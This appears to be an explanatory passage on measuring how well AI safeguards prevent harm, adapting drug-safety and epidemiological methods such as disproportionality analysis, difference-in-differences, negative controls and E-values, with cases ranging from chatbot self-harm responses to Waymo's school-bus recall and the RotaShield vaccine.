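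Near-universal coverage was also a problem in that study, because so many recent car models have the features that few cars of the same age lack them. PARTS subtracted an adjustment from its estimates for models from 2020 onward to avoid crediting the features with the benefits of a newer car. An analyst of safety training would need to do something similar, because the few AI models without safety training may be older, smaller or different in many other ways.

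One way to estimate a safeguard's effect is to compare complaints it should prevent with complaints it shouldn't affect. Suppose support staff for coding agents receive 30 complaints of deleted files from users with a safeguard against deletion and 40 from users without it. They also receive 900 complaints about dropped internet connections from the safeguarded group and 300 from the other. The safeguard shouldn't affect connections, so the dropped connections suggest that the safeguarded group used the agents three times as much. The safeguard's estimated effectiveness is 1 − (30/40) / (900/300), or 75%. But if cautious users both choose the safeguard and avoid giving agents access to important files, some of the 75% comes from their caution.

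Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took each drug, so they look at the mix of reports. If an unusually large share of one drug's reports are about liver damage, they investigate. *Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis and vaccination* shows how to calculate this disproportion, called the reporting odds ratio, from a table of four counts. The same calculation works equally well for an AI incident database.

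| | Self-harm incidents | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded systems | 20 | 180 |
| Other systems | 20 | 30 |

The reporting odds ratio is (20 × 30) / (180 × 20), or 0.17, which suggests that the safeguard prevents 83% of self-harm incidents. Allowing only for chance, the range is about 65% to 92%.

That conclusion requires that the safeguard not affect other incidents and that people use both groups of systems in the same way. If so, the 180 other incidents on safeguarded systems, compared with 30 on the rest, would mean that safeguarded systems had six times as many sessions. Since each group had 20 self-harm incidents, the rate per session would be one-sixth as high on safeguarded systems. Without those assumptions, the four counts are consistent with very different amounts of use.

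| Safeguarded sessions for every other session | Self-harm rate with the safeguard | Rate of other incidents with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 92% lower | 50% lower |
| 6 | 83% lower | the same |
| 2 | 50% lower | 3 times as high |
| 1 | the same | 6 times as high |

In the bottom row, the safeguard has no effect. The safeguarded systems just have more incidents of other kinds, perhaps because people use them for a wider range of tasks. An analyst with only the incident database could not tell these rows apart. Restricting the comparison to incidents that the safeguard clearly can't affect, such as copyright complaints, would help with the first requirement but not the second.

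Some reporting differences cancel out. If journalists cover one company twice as closely, both its counts double, so their ratio stays the same. But if a lawsuit over a suicide draws attention to self-harm on one chatbot, only its self-harm count rises. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists press coverage, legal cases and duplicate reports among the factors that distort drug data, and all three also affect AI incident databases.

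Drug researchers don't treat the ratio as a measure of risk. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reports that these ratios correlated only moderately to weakly with relative risks from proper studies. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* mentions a more encouraging result from 15 pairs of drugs and side effects, but the researchers had picked pairs that were already well established. *Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis and vaccination* treats a ratio below 1 as "no signal", not as a sign that the drug protects anyone. Someone who concludes from a low ratio that an AI safeguard works is therefore going further than drug researchers do with the same method.

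### Before and after

When a company gives a safeguard to everyone at once, an analyst can compare the incident rate before and after. But the rate might have changed even without the safeguard.

An *interrupted time series* deals with this by extending the earlier trend. Suppose harms per million sessions stood at 10 in January and fell by 5% a month, reaching 7.7 in June. The developer adds a filter in July, and by December the rate is 4. The old trend alone would have brought the rate down to 5.7 by December, so the filter's effectiveness is 1 − 4/5.7, or about 30%. Comparing December directly with June would overstate it at 48%. The analyst needs enough months of data to establish the trend, and has to assume that it would have continued and that nothing else important, such as the release of a new model, changed in July.

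*Difference-in-differences* uses a comparison group instead of a projected trend. Suppose a company adds a filter to its phone app but not to its website.

| Harms per million sessions | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, which gets the filter | 8 | 3 | 62% |
| Website, which doesn't | 9 | 6 | 33% |

The naive estimate is the app's whole fall, 62%. But the website's rate fell to two thirds of its earlier level without the filter. If the app's rate had done the same, it would have been 8 × 6/9, or 5.3. The filter's effectiveness is therefore

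E = 1 − 3/5.3 = 44%

The app and the website can start with different harm rates, but their rates need to have been following the same trend. The analyst can check this by seeing whether they moved together in earlier months. The estimate also depends on whether "the same trend" means the same percentage change or the same change in harms per million. The website's rate fell by 3 per million. If the app's rate had also fallen by 3 without the filter, it would have reached 5, and the filter's effectiveness would be 40%.

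The method is useful for incident data because changes that affect the app and the website in the same proportion cancel out. For example, if journalists' growing interest in AI doubles the reporting probability for both products, the estimate stays the same. Growth in use also cancels out if both products grow at the same pace, so the method can then work on raw counts. The method stops working if the filter itself changes reporting, for example because the company announces the filter and reporters go looking for failures.

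### What researchers have tried on AI

Few companies or researchers have published harm rates from before and after an AI safeguard. The closest example is OpenAI's October 2025 assessment of its update to GPT-5. For self-harm and two other subjects, it gives results from real use, automated tests and clinicians' evaluations. The table shows the fall in bad responses on each measure.

| | Real use | Automated tests, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against the older GPT-4o |
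|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures show an effect in the same direction, but they range from 39% to 94%. The clinicians compared different models than the automated tests did, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The figures for real use come from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Users' behavior probably didn't change enough in two months to explain a drop of 65%. But OpenAI also sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks, so the drop can't be attributed to any one safeguard. The 65% is also a drop in bad responses, not in the number of people harmed. OpenAI warns that its methods will change and later measurements may not be comparable,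 which would make a longer time series hard to build.

In internal testing, OpenAI compared responses with and without a later safeguard called safety summaries. Users had no meaningful preference between the two in everyday chats. This is useful evidence about whether the safeguard makes responses worse for ordinary users, but it doesn't show how much harm the safeguard prevents.

The OECD monitor's matching entries on chatbots and self-harm rose almost tenfold in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues found that most of them were duplicates or composite stories. Someone who relied on the monitor could easily have concluded that these safeguards were useless.

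Estimating a safeguard's effect from an incident rate requires an earlier rate to compare it with, even when the denominator is sound. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them, and roughly 3% of those conversations produced a sexualized image of a real person without consent. By then, xAI had put image generation behind a paywall, and nobody had measured the rate in the same way beforehand.

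An analyst would need to count incidents the same way before and after the safeguard. A language model flagged 2,643 of the Grok conversations, and human checking reduced the number to about 1,500. If an analyst had used the model's labels before a safeguard and the checked labels after it, the rate would have seemed to fall by 43% even if the safeguard did nothing.

Researchers have tested the effects of laws and policies more than those of filters. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake pornography site, closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the two as one event and looks for its effect on three other sites.

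They used a relative of difference-in-differences called a *synthetic control*. For each site's deepfake section, they built a comparison from a mix of the site's other pornography sections, weighted to follow the deepfake section closely before the event. The gap that opened afterwards was the estimated effect. On one site, the deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control.

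To judge whether chance could explain a gap like that, they repeated the calculation for each other section as if it had been the one affected. Of the 27 sections, the deepfake section diverged most from its control, relative to how well the two had matched before. If all 27 were equally likely to diverge most, the probability of it being the deepfake section would be 1 in 27, or 0.037. On the message board 4chan, the section where people request such images also diverged most, with about 3,300 extra posts a week. But only ten sections were available there, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10.

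Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event mainly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. The evidence against a large drop on these three sites is fairly good. Their claim that the law's passage caused posts to increase is much less certain. The synthetic control assumes that deepfake posts would have kept pace with other pornography, but image generators were spreading quickly in 2025, which would have increased AI-made pornography and hardly any other kind. On the site with 737 extra posts, posts had begun to exceed the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or were responding to a British one, but better image generators would have had the same effect.

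Abraham and colleagues used 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database to estimate the effects of 22 laws, company policies and international agreements. They used a regression to predict each month's incident count from a time trend, Google searches for "deepfake", and an exposure measure based on GitHub stars. They defined excess risk as the logarithm of the actual count minus the logarithm of the predicted count. They then compared average excess risk in the three months before and the three months after each policy.

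| | Before | After | Change, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's contest to detect deepfakes, December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California's deepfake laws, January 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update, August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
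| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

(The p-values allow for the number of policies tested.)

TikTok's update coincided with a large fall in excess risk. The later, broader frameworks coincided with no clear change or an increase. Abraham and colleagues infer that a policy can work when a company controls the platform where the harm happens, and that broad frameworks can't reach anonymous users of free software. These data can't support that theory, though it is a sensible one.

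The main problem is that there are too few incidents. The database recorded about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from then until February 2022, so a three-month window would contain less than one on average. At 0.3 a month, there is a 41% chance of seeing none in three months, so seeing none after TikTok's update would be unsurprising. The results must also depend on which small number replaced zero, since most months had no incidents and zero has no logarithm.

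Average excess risk also fell sharply between those two periods, even though incidents became slightly more frequent. The fall probably came from a rise in the predicted count as GitHub stars accumulated. If the fall of 1.78 is attributed to TikTok's update, then the rise of 1.77 must be attributed to Facebook's contest to detect deepfakes, and few people would believe that the contest did so much harm. California's laws and Facebook's ban on deepfakes also took effect within about five weeks of the contest, so the three-month windows overlap. Most of the EU AI Act's duties did not yet apply when it entered into force, so there was little reason to expect an effect within three months.

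Abraham and colleagues call these results descriptive, because nobody assigned the policies at random and other events overlapped with them. Their work on driverless cars gives an even stronger reason for caution. They ran a similar test on 17 events in that industry, and none had a statistically significant effect. One was Cruise's decision to stop operating in October 2023, whose effect they could check against California's compulsory reports. Cruise's collisions in those reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but driverless-car incidents in the news-based database rose by 0.37 standard deviations, because journalists were writing so much about Cruise.

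## What can make a correctly calculated rate misleading?

An analyst with accurate counts, complete exposure data and equally careful reviewers everywhere can still misjudge a safeguard's effect. Companies and users rarely choose at random which systems get a safeguard, and their reasons often relate to how likely harm already was. People may also behave differently once a safeguard is in place.

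### Safeguards go where the risk is

Doctors often prescribe insulin in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can seem to cause heart attacks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives this as an example of *confounding by indication*, in which the reason for giving a treatment is linked to the bad outcome. This kind of confounding usually makes the treatment look worse than it is. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* reviewed 117 articles on bias in drug studies and found that 38 mentioned confounding by indication, more than any other specific kind of confounding.

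AI developers and regulators put the most safeguards on the riskiest systems, much as doctors give the sickest patients the most treatment. A developer has more reason to put a bioweapon filter on its most capable model than on a small one, and the EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems and on models that pose "systemic risk". Suppose people make 20,000 attempts to misuse AI, half of them on safeguarded systems, and a system fails when it complies with an attempt.

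| | Safeguarded systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk attempts | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures among them | 90 (1%) | 40 (4%) |
| Low-risk attempts | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Failures among them | 1 (0.1%) | 36 (0.4%) |
| All failures | 91 (0.91%) | 76 (0.76%) |

The safeguard cuts failures by 75% for both kinds of attempt, yet the safeguarded systems fail 20% more often overall. This is Simpson's paradox with a full reversal, which the Israeli vaccine figures did not show. Applying the other systems' failure rates to the attempts that the safeguarded systems faced corrects for the mix. Without the safeguard, 9,000 attempts at 4% and 1,000 at 0.4% would have produced 364 failures. The safeguarded systems had 91, a quarter of that.

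Only a very uneven mix reverses the result. If 70% of the attempts on safeguarded systems and 30% of those on other systems were high-risk, the overall rates would be 0.73% and 1.48%, and the safeguard would seem to be 51% effective. That is still much too low, but it looks plausible, so an analyst is less likely to look for the error.

The timing of a safeguard can make it look more effective than it is. Companies often add a filter after an unusually bad month. Suppose a chatbot averages 10 harms per million sessions, with some random variation from month to month, and the company adds a filter after a month with 15. The next month's rate will probably be closer to 10 even if the filter does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. If the rate falls to 10, a useless filter will seem to have prevented a third of the harm.

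*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* describes several ways drug researchers can reduce confounding by indication, including comparing patients who take different drugs for the same condition. An AI analyst could similarly compare two filters that companies use on equally risky products. This would show which filter works better, but not how much either one helps compared with no filter.

### Careful people adopt safeguards first

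Optional safeguards tend to produce the opposite bias, making the safeguard look more effective than it is. A business that pays for an extra filter probably also trains its staff and reads its logs, so it would have had fewer incidents anyway. Vaccine researchers have the same problem, which they call the healthy vaccinee effect, because people who look after their health are more likely to get vaccinated. They can measure the effect by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people's rates of death from causes the vaccine could not have prevented.

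*Assessing healthy vaccinee effect in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies* (Chemaitelly, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) paired 812,583 people in Qatar who had received two doses with the same number who had received none. The members of each pair had the same sex, age group, nationality, chronic illnesses and history of infection. A COVID-19 vaccine shouldn't affect deaths from other causes, so the two groups should have had similar rates of such deaths. But in the first six months, the vaccinated group's rate was only 35% of the unvaccinated group's, so even a vaccine that did nothing would have seemed to prevent 65% of deaths.

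The most likely explanation is that people who were dying or could barely leave home didn't get vaccinated. Chemaitelly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who could not bathe without help had 13 times the risk of death and were 52% less likely to get a vaccine. A medical database may show that someone has heart disease but not that she can't bathe herself. The bias was strongest among people vulnerable to severe COVID-19, whose ratio over the whole study was 0.51, compared with 0.98 for everyone else.

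After six months the ratio rose to 1.52, meaning vaccinated people were dying of other causes more often than unvaccinated people. The two groups should have become more alike as the frailest unvaccinated people died, but that doesn't obviously explain why the gap reversed. Over the whole study of more than three years, the ratio was 0.76. An analyst who saw only that average would have underestimated how misleading the first six months were.

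Even a bias this large doesn't overturn the finding that the vaccine worked. There were 29 severe, critical or fatal cases of COVID-19 among the vaccinated and 630 among the unvaccinated, and the estimated effectiveness was 95.9%, a rate ratio of 0.041. If the bias of the first six months had applied in full throughout, the corrected rate ratio would be 0.041 / 0.35, or 0.12, and the vaccine would still prevent 88% of these cases. With the same correction, a safeguard that seemed to prevent half of all harm would seem to increase it by 43%, because 0.5 / 0.35 is 1.43.

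Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. In the Czech Republic, fewer than 100 of about 35,000 deaths in the summer of 2021 were from COVID-19, but *The Mirror of Erised* reports that death rates were much lower among people with two doses than among the unvaccinated. In the United States, *COVID-19 Vaccination and Non–COVID-19 Mortality Risk* found lower mortality from other causes among 6.4 million vaccinated people than among 4.6 million similar unvaccinated people.

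Adjusting for recorded differences doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* followed about 140,000 older people in Manitoba through six winters. The flu vaccine seemed to work better before the flu season than during it, which can't be a real effect of the vaccine. Adjusting for age, income, medical visits and existing illnesses made the vaccine look even better.

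Both biases can also occur together and hide each other. In an Austrian study from late 2021, *Effectiveness of the First and Second Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, people with two doses died of causes other than COVID-19 at 1.07 times the rate of unvaccinated people. The rates were similar because the vaccinated were older, which offset their better health. After adjustment for age, the ratio fell to 0.70, so they were much healthier than unvaccinated people of the same age.

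The exact figures won't carry over to AI, since businesses that decline a filter are not comparable to people near death. But the direction of the bias probably depends on who chooses the safeguard. A safeguard is likely to look worse than it is if a developer or regulator assigns it according to risk, and better than it is if customers choose it themselves.

### Blocked users go elsewhere

A safeguard can also affect systems without it. Suppose two chatbots each have a million sessions a month, and each helps with 100 harmful acts. Chatbot A adds a filter that stops 80 of its 100. Some of the people it blocks then go to Chatbot B and get help there.

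| Harmful acts per month | Before the filter | Nobody moves | 50 people move | All 80 move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chatbot B | 100 | 100 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 170 | 200 |
| A's rate compared with B's | the same | 80% lower | 87% lower | 89% lower |

As more people move, the filter looks better but achieves less, which is called *displacement*. In the last column, the filter seems to be 89% effective but has prevented nothing. A difference-in-differences study with Chatbot B as the comparison group would also give 89%, because the method assumes that the filter doesn't affect Chatbot B.

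An analyst can look for displacement by adding up the harm on both chatbots, or by checking whether Chatbot B's rate jumped when Chatbot A's filter was introduced. Neither check works if people move to a model they run at home, where nobody records what they do. The company that added the filter would then see its own incidents fall by 80% and could honestly report a success.

Safeguards seldom push all misuse to other systems, because some people give up when the first system refuses and others end up with a less capable one. The closure of the deepfake site MrDeepfakes may have moved activity to other sites, but for most AI safeguards, nobody knows how many blocked users go elsewhere.

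### Attempts that nobody counts

The natural denominator for deliberate misuse is the number of attempts, but outsiders almost never know that number. Mengesha and colleagues write that "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported".

One attempt to estimate the share of AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms that led to a data breach had, as its best source, an annual report by the telecommunications company Verizon. The breaches Verizon recorded at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between one year and the next, while those it recorded across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In the second year, about 96% of the incidents recorded at large firms were breaches. That is surely higher than attackers' actual success rate, probably because firms call in outside investigators after a breach but deal with failed attacks themselves.

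Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there are 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms worldwide, but they had no measure of how often anyone attacks those firms, so they called the trend unclassifiable. They also could not classify deepfake investment scams, because nobody counts the approaches that people ignore. Even successful scams are poorly recorded. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organization. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using a measure of the general population instead of the number of people scammers had targeted, and they call this "a rather weak denominator".

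A success rate based on a complete count of attempts can still mislead, because safeguards may discourage some people from trying. Suppose amateurs make 900 attempts to misuse a chatbot and succeed 10% of the time, while experts make 100 attempts and succeed 50% of the time. Together they succeed in 140 of 1,000 attempts, or 14%. A new safeguard halves both success rates, and most of the amateurs give up, leaving 100 attempts by amateurs and 100 by experts. They now succeed in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. The success rate rises slightly even though the number of successes falls by 79%.

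### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

A programmer who refuses to give an AI agent access to a live database might change their mind once the agent has a safeguard against deleting files. Psychologists and economists call this *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly suggested in 1975 that drivers protected by safety rules would drive less carefully.

A shift toward riskier tasks can make an effective safeguard look almost useless. Suppose an agent causes 20 harms per million risky tasks and 2 per million routine ones, and a safeguard halves both rates. If users respond by raising the share of risky tasks from 10% to 30%, the overall harm rate falls only from 3.8 to 3.7 per million.

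Evidence from road safety suggests that compensation on this scale is unusual. Seat belts are a good test because they protect only people inside the car, so if belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for this in US data, but did find that belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. They found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, with no clear change in deaths outside them. A few versions of their analysis showed a rise in deaths outside cars, mostly those that gave populous states more weight, so some compensation remains possible.

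Researchers have also studied whether bicycle helmets make cyclists reckless. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies, of which 18 did not support the idea, three were mixed and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory. In one of them, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap, and those with the helmet took more risks in a computer task. The result is intriguing, but the participants were not cycling. Ten of the 23 studies found that helmet wearers ride more safely than non-wearers, which is the same bias as the healthy vaccinee effect.

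The evidence on driver-assistance systems is less reassuring. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) compared 6,318 car models in Israel and found roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets for models with warning systems. The association appeared only in models whose drivers also collected many parking tickets. The study did not follow the same drivers before and after they got a warning system, so the association may exist because people who like to drive fast buy newer cars.

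Whether people compensate also depends on the safeguard. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a review in which Hedlund names four factors: whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a reason to change their behavior, and how much control they have. Most chatbot users can't see an output filter, so they have little reason to react to it. An agent advertised as protected against deleting files seems much more likely to change what people do.

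A rate per session treats all sessions as equally risky, but people give AI agents more to do over time. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026, and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Better models and growing familiarity, rather than any safeguard, could explain both trends. Still, both are reasons to doubt that a session in April carried the same risk as one in October.

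Whether risk compensation counts as a bias depends on the question. A user who wants to know how much the safeguard helps with a particular task should compare similar tasks, which gives 50% in the example above. A regulator deciding whether to require the safeguard should include the change in users' behavior, which gives about 3%. The regulator should also consider that users completed more risky tasks, which is presumably why they attempted them.

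### Testing a result

The simplest test is to split the data by risk, as in the table of high-risk and low-risk attempts, and see whether the effect changes. This works only for recorded differences, and small groups give unstable results. In that table, the safeguarded systems had one failure in 1,000 low-risk attempts. A second failure would have lowered the estimated effectiveness for those attempts from 75% to 50%.

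An analyst can look for unrecorded differences by using a *negative-control outcome*, which *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* defines as one that the treatment cannot plausibly affect. In Qatar, this outcome was deaths from other causes. PARTS similarly checked whether cars with automatic braking were struck from behind less often.

Suppose businesses that use a medical filter have 60% fewer dangerous medical answers per million sessions than businesses that don't, and 30% fewer leaks of customers' data. The filter can't prevent leaks, so its users are probably more careful in general. If carelessness affects both kinds of incident equally, the corrected rate ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57, and the filter prevents about 43% of dangerous answers instead of 60%.

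*Negative controls and how to use them* explains that a negative control must be subject to the same hidden confounding as the outcome of interest, and advises researchers to state the expected direction of the bias in advance. Spelling mistakes would be a poor control for dangerous medical answers, because a careful business might not bother to fix them. *Negative controls* adds that a reassuring result can come from two biases that cancel out, as they nearly did in the unadjusted Austrian figures, and that a worrying one can come from measurement errors.

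An analyst without a suitable control can still ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. Let *a* be how many times as common the factor is in one group as in the other, and *b* how many times it multiplies the risk of harm. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that the factor can't distort the ratio of the two groups' rates by more than

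(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

The *E-value* is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. For a rate ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its reciprocal. A safeguard with a rate ratio of 0.2, which seems to prevent 80% of harm, gives 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the E-value is 5 + √20, or about 9.5. If the safeguard had no effect, a hidden factor could produce this result only if it were at least 9.5 times as common in one group and multiplied the risk by at least 9.5, or if one of those numbers were smaller and the other larger. These figures apply after any adjustments the analyst has already made.

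The E-value covers only confounding, so a high value doesn't rule out displacement or unequal reporting. It also doesn't show whether a confounding factor exists, and it is not the probability that the safeguard works.

Few hidden factors in medicine are as strong as 9.5, but factors that strong may be common with AI. In the table of misuse attempts, high-risk attempts were 9 times as common on safeguarded systems as on the others, and they were 10 times as likely to succeed as low-risk attempts. If people with harmful aims avoided safeguarded systems instead, and the two groups of systems swapped their mixes of attempts, a useless safeguard would have a failure rate of 0.76%, against 3.64% for the other systems. It would seem to prevent 79% of failures. People who want help with a crime have a reason to avoid filtered chatbots, and they are probably far more than ten times as likely as other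 users to get a harmful answer.

For this reason, in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) give no cutoff for a good E-value. They advise researchers to name the hidden factors that worry them and compare the E-value with the strength of factors they can measure. They also warn that even a large E-value is weak evidence if several important factors are missing.

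VanderWeele and Mathur also want researchers to report the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. If the rate ratio is 0.2 but the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6, the E-value for 0.6 is only 2.7. In a survey they discuss, 33 of 87 articles gave the E-value for the main estimate alone, which nearly always makes the finding look more robust.

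## When does a raw count justify action?

Adjusting a harm rate for confounding can take years, and some decisions can't wait. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus as children were getting off. Twenty-five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering about 2,000 robotaxis. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report, no crashes and no injuries as the evidence.

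NHTSA considered a single reported Waymo incident significant because of how far the company's cars had driven. They had covered roughly 100 million miles by then and were adding about 2 million each week, so NHTSA reasoned that they had very likely done the same thing before without anyone reporting it. A low rate of reported incidents over that many miles is reassuring only if someone has been counting the failures.

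### What one event can prove

A single failure is enough to disprove a claim that the failure can't happen. If a developer says its filter blocks every request for a nerve agent recipe, one recipe that gets through disproves the claim, whether the filter has handled a thousand requests or a billion. A claim that the filter blocks 99% of such requests could still be true, and testing it would require the total number of those requests.

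An event can also lead investigators to its cause. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers traced a rise in its cars passing school buses to an August software release. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behavior, and the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo finished correcting the software on November 17 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, although none had hit anyone. Its safety board had considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still chose a recall. The recall was sensible because the comparison with human drivers matters little when a company knows the fault and can fix it with an update.

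After correcting its software, Waymo said it believed its cars were better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had confirmed a total of 24 violations by January. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which places "a majority" of the incidents after November 17, 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

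Those incidents refute any claim that Waymo's cars had stopped passing school buses, but they don't show that the correction was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, when Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week. The period since then has been much longer, and Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week during it. If Waymo drove ten times as many miles after the correction as it did with the faulty software, a correction that cut the incident rate by 80% would still be followed by twice as many incidents. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which NHTSA is trying to establish.

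### Fifteen reports of a blocked bowel

Health officials often have to act on reports of side effects before anyone knows the rate. They did so with RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhea in small children. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Chance could explain the difference. The United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998, with a warning on the package insert, and officials watched for further cases.

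By July 7, 1999, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects had received 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US public health agency, compared them with the number that would have occurred anyway. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the normal rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year. The week after each dose should therefore have produced

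1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) = 14.7 cases

CDC's estimate of the usual number of blocked bowels was 14 to 16. There were 11 comparable reports, so vaccinated infants seemed to be having slightly fewer than usual.

The CDC recognized the flaw in this comparison. The expected number covered every case, but the reports covered only cases that someone had linked to the vaccine and reported. If doctors had reported a third of the cases, the true number would have been 33, more than twice what chance would produce.

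Two small studies also suggested a risk. In the week after a dose, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years at a Californian health system and 292 in Minnesota. CDC was struck by their similarity, but the Californian rate came from one infant and the Minnesotan rate from three, so the close match was mostly luck. CDC accepted that none of its evidence was conclusive.

CDC recommended suspending the RotaShield vaccine on July 16, according to its notice *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. By the time the manufacturer withdrew it on October 15, doctors had confirmed 101 cases of intussusception, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that later investigations estimated the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants.

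The suspension would have been a good decision even if the vaccine had proved harmless. Rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, and CDC expected better data within several months. A false alarm would have delayed doses for some infants and reduced trust somewhat, but it probably would have caused little extra illness.

The permanent withdrawal did much more harm. The next rotavirus vaccine did not reach American infants until February 2006, according to *A qualitative assessment of factors influencing acceptance of a new rotavirus vaccine*. CDC estimated that rotavirus caused 50,000 hospital stays and 20 deaths a year in the United States, and 600,000 deaths a year worldwide. If all of the roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year had received RotaShield, and it had prevented 80% of the hospital stays, there would have been 40,000 fewer stays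 a year and 400 to 800 more blocked bowels. The case for the vaccine was stronger still in poorer countries, where most of the deaths occurred, and *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* says the withdrawal delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide.

Nobody could have made that comparison from 15 reports. *Childhood Intussusception* notes that two later vaccines also cause one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, and that the World Health Organization recommends both. Officials could judge that risk acceptable because researchers had measured it.

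### What a clean record can show

People also draw conclusions from a count of zero. Suppose each session with a chatbot has the same small probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that n sessions all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

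p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if no harm is observed in n sessions, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. A million clean sessions are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 per million, which would mean 3,000 harms in a billion sessions. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record isn't enough to show that. The rule assumes that reviewers would have noticed any harm. If they catch only half of all harms, the limit doubles to 6/n.

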